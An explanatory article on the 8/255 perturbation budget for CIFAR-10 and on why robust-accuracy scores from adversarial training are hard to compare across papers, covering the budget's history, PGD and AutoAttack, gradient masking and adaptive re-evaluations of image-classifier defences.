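# The 8/255 perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 and why adversarial training results under it are hard to compare

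## What the 8/255 budget allows and how adversarial training uses it

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand deliberately altered inputs by training it on images with small changes that push it towards a wrong answer. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a 0-to-255 scale. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 and call it the perturbation budget, ε. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) identifies CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as the most commonly reported task on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers.

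Scores from different papers often cannot be compared directly, even when the papers use the same dataset and the same budget. The budget limits only what the attacker may do to an image. Papers can still differ in how thoroughly the attacker searches within that limit, and in nearly everything about how the researchers trained the network.

### CIFAR-10 and adversarial examples

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so one image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. A classifier that guesses at random gets 10% of the test images right.

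*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one so that the model gives the wrong output. The term goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a wrong label of their choice. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a scale where black and white are 0 and 1) made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes less than a tenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

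### The L-infinity ball

Anyone who claims a model is robust needs to say what it is robust to. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this the threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the usual CIFAR-10 setting, the attacker aims for any wrong label and knows the whole network, including its weights (a "white-box" attack), and the 8/255 budget describes the attacker's capabilities.

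The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest single entry. The L-infinity ball of radius ε around an image $x$ is the set of all valid images in which no value differs from the corresponding value of $x$ by more than ε:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\,x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{and}\ 0 \le x'_i \le 255 \ \text{for every } i\,\}$$

With ε = 8, the attacker may change a colour value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may become anything from 0 to 11, and a value of 250 anything from 242 to 255, because colour values must stay between 0 and 255. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives this operation as a clipping formula that raises the altered value to at least $\max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$, then lowers it to at most $\min(255, x_i + \varepsilon)$, where $x_i$ is the original value.

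The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image independently, each by up to 8 in either direction. A value that isn't near 0 or 255 therefore has 17 possible whole-number settings. If every value has 17, there are 17^3,072 possible images, a number with about 3,780 digits, which is far too many to try them all.

Most code divides colour values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The budget then becomes 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, which some papers round to 0.031. It also helps to see how long such a perturbation is in the ordinary Euclidean sense, the L2 norm. If every value moves by the full amount, the length is

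$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.74.$$

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) has a separate CIFAR-10 ranking for attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5. The corners of the 8/255 ball are about three and a half times as far from the original image as that budget allows. However, the L2 budget lets an attacker change a single colour value by half its range, which the 8/255 ball forbids. Neither budget allows every perturbation the other does, so a score under one norm does not convert into a score under the other.

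Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why changes this small can matter. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε × n × m, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that shift is about 96 times m. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel out, and if all the weights are equally large, the typical shift is only about 1.74 times m. Neural networks are not linear, so these figures are an illustration, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

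The ball is meant to hold only images that still show the same object. Croce and colleagues use budgets from earlier work that, they write, keep the true label unchanged. The 2021 critique of RobustBench argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors identify images altered by the benchmark's attacks almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum, arguing that a network that fails inside such a ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. A common limit can still be used to compare training methods, whichever side is right about whether the budget measures something useful.

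### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image by the worst loss anywhere in its ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

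The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing the image within the budget while the network stays fixed. The outer minimization adjusts the network's weights to make that loss low. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed.

In practice, training alternates between the two problems. The training program takes a small batch of images, attacks the current network with each one, and then makes an ordinary weight update using the altered images as training data. Danskin's theorem justifies computing the update at the perturbation that maximizes the loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because common network layers are not smooth and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed instead to their training curves, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

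### One step or many

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. FGSM uses only the sign, changing each value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This is the optimal attack on a linear model because the L-infinity limit applies to each value separately. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained with FGSM, giving equal weight to the clean and altered versions of each image, and on MNIST the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

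In a deep network the gradient changes across the ball, and one long jump can miss the worst points. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. For the L-infinity ball, this is the clipping described above. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, its steps follow the gradient upwards to increase the loss. Suppose a colour value starts at 120, the attack begins at 117, the step size is 2, and the gradient for that value stays positive. The value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection sets it back to 128, where it stays.

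Someone who runs PGD has to settle several things that the budget does not settle:

- Step size and number of steps. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1 and a rule that gives 10 steps at ε = 8, just enough to travel from the original image to the edge of the ball. For training on CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2, and for their hardest test 20 steps of the same size. The usual label, PGD-7 or PGD-20, records the steps and omits their size.
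- The starting point. An attack can begin at the original image or at a random point in the ball. A random start gives the attack a different region to search each time.
- Restarts. A tester can run the whole attack several times from different random points and count an image as lost if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues saw no need for this during training, since each image gets a new starting point whenever it comes round again.

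Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so training with PGD-7 takes roughly eight such pairs of passes per weight update, compared with one in ordinary training. This extra computation explains much of the interest in single-step methods. It is also one reason researchers with different amounts of compute train with different attacks.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) concluded that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. They found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations and that the choice of a fixed step size strongly affects the result.

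### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly at every point of the ball around the image. The ball includes the original image, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can compute the true figure for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. What papers report is the share of test images still correctly classified after a particular attack has tried and failed. Say a network gets 8,500 of the 10,000 test images right and PGD fools it on 3,300 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 52%. (Dividing by the 8,500 instead would give 61%. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ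 on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified image, so the denominator is worth checking.)

This measured number is an upper bound, because a successful attack proves that the ball contains a damaging image, but a failed attack may have missed one. If a tester adds a second attack and keeps the worse outcome for each image, the score can only stay the same or fall. Carlini and colleagues stress that the outcomes must be combined image by image, since two attacks that each leave 52% of images correctly classified may break different images and together leave fewer.

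*cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) kept a public table of attacks on one fixed network at ε = 8. The network's accuracy was 55.55% under FGSM and 47.04% under PGD with 20 steps. Ten random restarts of PGD lowered it to 45.21%, and another attack lowered it to 44.71% in August 2018. The group's paper had reported that PGD runs from 100,000 random starts ended at very similar losses, but this evidently still allowed restarts to lower accuracy by almost two points.

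When a network's design or training hampers an attack, accuracy under that attack can be far higher than accuracy in the true worst case. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treat accuracy under a given attack as a stand-in for the worst case and warn that training may improve only the stand-in. They used attacks that need no gradients to cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero. AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) broke images that AutoAttack had missed on two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

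Certification methods give a lower bound on true robust accuracy by proving that no adversarial example exists within a given ball around an image. Croce and colleagues left them out of RobustBench because the bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models that weren't trained for certification.

Rankings based on upper bounds are also less reliable than they look. Using the same attack removes one source of difference between two papers, but the attack may come closer to the worst case on one network than on the other. If one network scores 55% and another 53% under the same attack, the second could therefore be the more robust of the two.

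### What must accompany a score

"Robust accuracy of 52% at 8/255" is an incomplete statement. To know what it means, a reader needs the following:

- The budget, with its norm and scale, for training as well as for testing.
- The attack, including its loss function, steps, step size, starting point and restarts. Carlini and colleagues also ask authors to verify that doubling the number of iterations does not make the attack more successful.
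- The architecture. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against PGD could end up predicting one class for every image, while larger networks learned to resist the same attack.
- The training data. RobustBench marks entries that use extra data because, according to Croce and colleagues, it gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy.
- The schedule, meaning how long training lasts and when the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) drops.
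- The checkpoint rule, which decides which saved state of the network the authors report. In a single CIFAR-10 training run by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, robust accuracy under PGD-10 was 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate and 48.6% at the end.

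## How 8/255 became the CIFAR-10 convention

The 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10 comes from the 2017 paper in which Mądry and colleagues set out the min-max objective. They gave no reason for the number. Earlier papers had used budgets from a single colour step up to most of the colour range, and only some explained their choice. The 8/255 budget seems to have spread because the paper came with a network that anyone could download, and that network held up in 2018 when most rival defences failed.

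### Budgets before 2017

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues set no perturbation budget because they were looking for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues justified an L-infinity limit by the precision of ordinary digital images, which store each colour value in 8 bits and lose any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. They argued that a classifier should therefore ignore a perturbation if every entry is too small for the camera or file format to record.

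Taken literally, that argument limits the budget to less than one step. Their example on ImageNet photographs comes close, with an ε of 0.007, which they equate with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. On MNIST they used a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 of 255 steps. Their separate reason for this was that the digits are essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered images easily.

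For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 and gave no reason. FGSM at that size produced an error rate of 87.15% on a convolutional network, which gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The researchers had first preprocessed the images so that the values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their budget was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation of the processed data. It doesn't translate directly into colour steps, so it would be wrong to read 0.1 as 25 steps of 255 and conclude that the budget later shrank by two thirds.

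Budgets in whole colour steps appear in two 2016 papers by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, both on ImageNet. In the first, they tried budgets from 2 to 128. At the top of that range, FGSM made the pictures unrecognizable to people as well as to the network. They kept all further experiments to 16 or less, because changes that small look like slight noise, if people notice them at all, and the attacks still often succeed. They then printed and photographed altered images at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reports results for the same four values, and neither paper singles out 8.

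The second paper also advises against training at a single fixed ε, which later became standard practice. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained this way became robust only to that ε, so they drew a new value between 0 and 16 at random for each training example. Mądry and colleagues trained at a fixed budget and found that accuracy at smaller budgets was at least as high as at the training value. The results may differ because the 2016 work trained against a one-step attack and the 2017 work against an attack with several steps.

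At the high end, Mądry and colleagues point to a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the classes apart. High accuracy at that budget is therefore possible only if the attack is weak.

### The 2017 experiments

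For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, and a version with layers ten times wider. They randomly cropped and flipped the training images and standardized each one. The training attack was PGD from a random start, with 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8. They tested each network on all 10,000 test images, again at ε = 8. For comparison, they also trained the same designs on clean images and on FGSM examples.

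| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD-7 examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Original width | PGD-7 examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |

The third row became the field's reference point. PGD training lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by about 8 points and raised its accuracy under PGD-20 from 3.5% to 45.8%. The original-width network did somewhat worse on every measure, an effect of architecture that a later section covers. Mądry and colleagues described the robustness as significant but "still far from satisfactory".

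Someone could quote 56.1%, 50.0% or 45.8% from that row as the network's robust accuracy at 8/255. The paper also reports results for transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the perturbation on another network and applies it to this one. The network correctly classified 64.2% of PGD-7 examples made on an independently trained copy and 86.0% of those made on a copy with ordinary training, barely below its clean accuracy.

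The main text gives no specific reason for the number 8, only a general appeal to perception. Mądry and colleagues write that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity between images, call the L-infinity ball a natural choice that others had recently studied, and leave better notions of similarity to future research. This supports using a small ball, but it would support 4 or 12 as well as 8. The appendices, which cover Danskin's theorem, transfer attacks, the inner workings of the MNIST network and additional figures, contain no argument for 8 either. Mądry and colleagues compare a particular budget with human vision only once, when they remark that the largest L2 perturbations on MNIST could confuse a person.

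The most likely source of the 8 is *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which uses perturbation sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a 0-to-255 scale. Mądry and colleagues cite the paper and use the same scale, but they never say they took the number from it, so this is a guess.

### The public challenge

In July 2017 the group published its training code and network architecture and invited other researchers to attack a network whose weights it kept secret. It had already run a similar contest on handwritten digits, which *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues) describes in nearly the same words. The CIFAR-10 rules set the budget at 8.0 and give no reason for it either.

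Entrants could not choose the budget. Each submitted a single file with altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and a script checked that the attack was valid before measuring the secret network's accuracy on those images. The strongest attack in this first phase was the organizers' own transfer attack, which reduced accuracy to 63.39%. On 10 December 2017, the organizers released the network's weights and opened a second table for white-box attacks.

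Madry and colleagues wrote that they hoped work on defences would adopt a similar format, to improve reproducibility and "empirical comparisons". In the meantime, the challenge let other researchers test new attacks on the same known network at the same budget, and gave them code for a baseline that new defences could try to beat.

Under PGD-20, the challenge network had 47.04% accuracy and the paper's own wide network had 45.8%. The two differed by 1.2 points even though the group nominally used the same method, attack and budget for both. Later papers that compare their results with "Madry et al." may be using either figure.

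### How the 2018 re-evaluations fixed the setting

In early 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested the defences in nine papers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and reported the results in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that some part of the defence made the gradient missing, random or otherwise unusable, so PGD could not follow it reliably. The researchers designed attacks that got around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

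They tested each defence at the budget its own authors had claimed, which makes their results a small census of the budgets in use. Six of the nine papers concerned CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Budget (0-to-1 scale) | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (Buckman et al.) | 0.031 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon et al.) | 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma et al.) | 0.031 | 5% |
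| PixelDefend (Song et al.) | 0.031 | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training (Na et al.) | 0.015 | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training (Madry et al.) | 0.031 | 47% |

(Buckman et al. and Song et al. proposed combining their methods with adversarial training, and the table has the scores without it. Ma et al. offered a way to detect adversarial examples and did not intend it as a defence.)

Five of the six defenses had therefore settled on a budget of 0.031 before anyone re-evaluated them. In the re-evaluation, only the two forms of adversarial training were as robust as originally claimed, and of those, only the PGD version scored high at that budget.

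Uesato and colleagues reached much the same result with their gradient-free attack, which nudges the image in random directions and compares the outcomes. At ε = 8 it cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to below 10% and left the PGD-trained network close to its original 47%. The budget alone doesn't determine the accuracy reported for a defence. Athalye and colleagues give PixelDefend's claimed accuracy at the same budget as 46% with an ordinary network, whereas Uesato and colleagues list a starting accuracy of 75% after standardizing the test conditions across defences.

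Within about a year of Madry et al.'s paper, other researchers were using its budget on precedent alone. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, cite both re-evaluations as showing that only adversarial training significantly improved robustness. They abbreviate its settings to "7–2–8" (7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8), describe them as the convention for CIFAR-10, and adopt them as their default because Madry et al. had used them.

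The notation never became fully uniform. Athalye and colleagues equate 0.031 with 8/256, while most later papers write 8/255. The difference is too small to matter when an attack can use fractional colour values. But 0.031 is only about 7.9/255, so an attacker who must save the result as an ordinary 8-bit image can change each value by at most 7.

### Exceptions, and other datasets

Cascade adversarial training was evaluated at a budget of 0.015, roughly half the usual 8/255. Its 15% accuracy under attack could not be compared directly with the 47% for PGD training, so Athalye and colleagues looked up the PGD-trained network's accuracy at the smaller budget and found that it was more than 70%. Results at different budgets can be compared only if at least one of the networks has also been measured at the other's budget.

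On MNIST the usual budget became 0.3, which is about 77 steps of 255 and nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at this value with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, and it still classified 89.3% of test images correctly under their strongest attack. They found that the network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of these did little more than compare a pixel with a threshold. A digit made of nearly black and nearly white pixels survives thresholding even after large changes to those pixels. Pixel values in photographs are not split this way, so neither the budget nor the score carries over to CIFAR-10.

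ImageNet took longer to get a standard budget. The usual budget is now 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 figure, but for several years it varied from paper to paper. Uesato and colleagues attacked ImageNet defences at ε = 2/255. Athalye and colleagues attacked one of the same defences, which randomly resizes and pads the image, at 0.031, about four times as much. Accuracy fell to below 1% in the first attack and to zero in the second, so the budget made no practical difference here. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) uses a fixed training budget of 16/255 as its ImageNet baseline, following earlier work by Xie et al., and tests at 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.

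A common test bed does not guarantee sound comparisons. DEEPSEC, a 2019 study, set out to evaluate existing attacks and defences systematically on one platform. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, called its results fundamentally flawed. He objected, among other things, that it tested defences with attacks built against undefended networks, used faulty implementations that made methods look weaker than they were, and averaged each defence's score over attacks when only the most effective attack should count.

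Mądry and colleagues' results for their wide network at ε = 8 show how much two of these errors can matter. The network's accuracy is 86.0% on PGD examples transferred from an undefended copy, about 64% when averaged over the nine attacks they list for it, and 45.8% under the strongest attack.

### A shared number or a justified one

A shared budget is useful wherever the number came from, because it lets readers compare defences directly. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, had a claimed accuracy of 80% at 0.031 when combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30% with a better attack. Because the plain PGD-trained network had been tested at the same budget, readers could immediately see that adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Galloway and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the convention,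 grant that the field had few standards for assessing robustness and that a single L-infinity figure makes comparison convenient.

They object that using a single figure rewards researchers for fitting their methods to one kind of attack at one size. They call ε a "poorly characterized constant" that much of the literature had chosen with limited intuition, and they argue that a principled budget would differ from image to image. As evidence, they compare the wide network from the challenge with a four-layer network that has 0.4% as many parameters. Under L-infinity attacks, the small network does better only at budgets above 40, where both have lost most of their accuracy, so this result is weak evidence. A second test, which randomly swaps colour values between positions in the image, provides stronger evidence. With 26% of the values swapped, the small network still classified 63.1% of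 images correctly and the challenge network 31.7%, so the challenge network's robustness inside the 8/255 ball had not carried over to this other kind of disturbance.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* provides a cleaner example because both its methods face the same kind of attack. On ImageNet, adapting the training budget to each image improved clean accuracy by more than 10 points over the fixed-budget baseline. It also gave better robust accuracy at small test budgets such as 4/255, but its robust accuracy was 13 points worse at 16/255. In this case, an arbitrary choice between those two test budgets would have decided which method looked better.

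An unexplained budget is therefore good enough for testing whether one method beats another at that budget, provided everything else is equal. Claiming that a network is safe against real attackers, or that one method is more robust in general, requires an argument for the budget's size. Athalye and colleagues ask authors for something more modest, a specific, testable claim that states the norm, the budget and the attacker's access. Their sample claim uses a budget of 0.031. Galloway and colleagues want researchers to test over the full range of perturbation sizes and report how accuracy falls. Such a test requires no retraining, and Mądry and colleagues had already plotted accuracy against ε for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in 2017.

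## How the choice of attack changes the score at a fixed budget

The same network can get very different scores at 8/255, depending on how well the attack searches the allowed perturbations. In a typical case, a wide residual network trained with the method from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) classified 51.31% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. That gap of nearly nine points is much larger than the 0.46-point gain that *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports over the strongest earlier method of its kind.

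### Steps, step size and restarts

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took one published score apart setting by setting. The defence, by Pang et al., combines several small networks and trains them to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong classes, so that a single perturbation should struggle to fool them all. Its published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Tramèr and colleagues kept the networks and the budget and strengthened the attack:

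| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Adding the Brendel and Bethge attack | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the surviving images | 0% |

With the original settings, an attack that begins at the unmodified image reaches the edge of the ball only if all ten steps go in the same direction. The Brendel and Bethge attack instead starts from a heavily distorted image that the network already misclassifies, then moves along the border between correct and incorrect classifications towards the unmodified image.

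This ensemble was trained without adversarial examples and evidently had almost no robustness. The choice of attack changes the scores of networks trained against PGD much less. For example, ten restarts lowered the public challenge network's score by less than two points.

A tester can't know in advance how many PGD steps are enough. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that an accurate estimate of robustness may take thousands of iterations. Its method reduces the computation by ending a run early when more steps of the same fixed size can't improve the attack.

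### The loss function

PGD usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The network computes its probabilities from raw class scores, called logits and written $z_i$, with $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient that PGD follows is then

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

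If the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to zero. For example, if a network with three classes outputs logits of 10, 7 and 4, the first for the correct class, $p_y$ is about 0.95 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 doesn't change its ranking of the classes for any image, so its true robust accuracy stays the same. But the wrong classes now have probabilities of about $e^{-300}$ or less, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The computed gradient is therefore zero, and PGD stays where it started.

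Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon et al. at a budget of 0.031. An improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack suite lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no predictions, made ordinary PGD far more effective.

Their remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

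$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the three-class example, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication by 100. The loss is positive only when the network's answer is wrong.

Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 networks across several datasets. The best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Replacing the fixed step size with an automatic one lowered these averages to 54.00% and 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces much of the error in cross-entropy gradients to underflow and rounding, and reports that a suitably rescaled loss produces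 stronger attacks than DLR on CIFAR-10.

### Gradient masking

The multiplied logits are a case of gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples but no useful gradient leading to them. Tramèr and colleagues give an even simpler example, an undefended network whose final logits are rounded to, say, two decimal places. A tiny change to one colour value moves a logit from 2.3147 to 2.3148, and both round to 2.31. The computed gradient is zero, so PGD fails, although the network's decisions are practically the same as without rounding. An attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the outputs for two images that are further apart.

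Athalye and colleagues sorted the masking they found in 2018 into three kinds and developed a technique against each:

- Some defences, such as thermometer encoding, contain an operation with no usable derivative. The attacker runs the real defence forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Some defences are random, so a single gradient may point in a misleading direction. The attacker averages over several random draws. Ten draws per step gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network.
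- Some defences run a long optimization before classifying, which makes gradients explode or vanish. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid differentiating through that loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" also lists five signs that a defense is hiding useful gradients from the attacker: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradient access beat attacks with it, unlimited perturbations fail to reach 100% success, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had shown the second sign in its own paper, where its accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack but 67% under examples transferred from another network.

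A defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the checks might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had nonetheless begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

### Attacks tailored to the defence

Athalye and colleagues recommended adaptive attacks, which someone designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Authors took up the advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers with such an evaluation grew from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got around every one, using only known techniques. Three of the CIFAR-10 results are at or very near the usual budget:

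| Defence | Budget | Published accuracy | Accuracy after re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training (Xiao et al.) | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (Verma and Swami) | 0.031 | 57% | below 5% |
| Mixup inference (Pang et al.) | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at any point is accurate only very close to that point. PGD with 400 steps, ten times the original number, found adversarial examples more or less by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, and 100 such steps reduced accuracy to almost zero. They also found that adding the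 defence to adversarial training had made it less effective.

Mixup inference is a defence that blends each input with other images and averages the network's outputs over the blends. Its measured robustness depends heavily on how well the attack accounts for the blending. The same defended network scored 63.4% under an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% under its developers' adaptive attack, which averaged perturbations from several separate runs. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of PGD, the network scored 43.9%, against 42.5% without the defence, so all or very nearly all of the apparent benefit came from the weakness of the earlier attacks.

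*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences it studied. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* partly disputes this. Its program assembles attacks from reusable parts, and on 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. The program can only combine parts its designers supply, so this result weakens the claim without refuting it.

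### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein wanted a test with nothing for the tester to tune. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD with an automatic step size and the cross-entropy loss. It makes one run of 100 iterations.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same step-size rule with a form of the DLR loss that pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. It makes nine runs of 100 iterations, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong class.
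3. Targeted FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine target classes. It succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, and may query the network 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

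APGD's step size starts at twice the budget, which is 16/255 here. In a 100-iteration run, APGD checks progress after 22, 41 and 57 iterations and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss and the step size have both stayed the same since then. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The attack therefore searches across the whole ball before refining the most promising region.

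Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published networks without random components, and all but one scored lower than their original papers reported. Their main results include 28 CIFAR-10 networks at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or 0.031. Ten of these are listed below by the papers' authors, with accuracy in per cent. Some of the published figures come from a subset of the test images.

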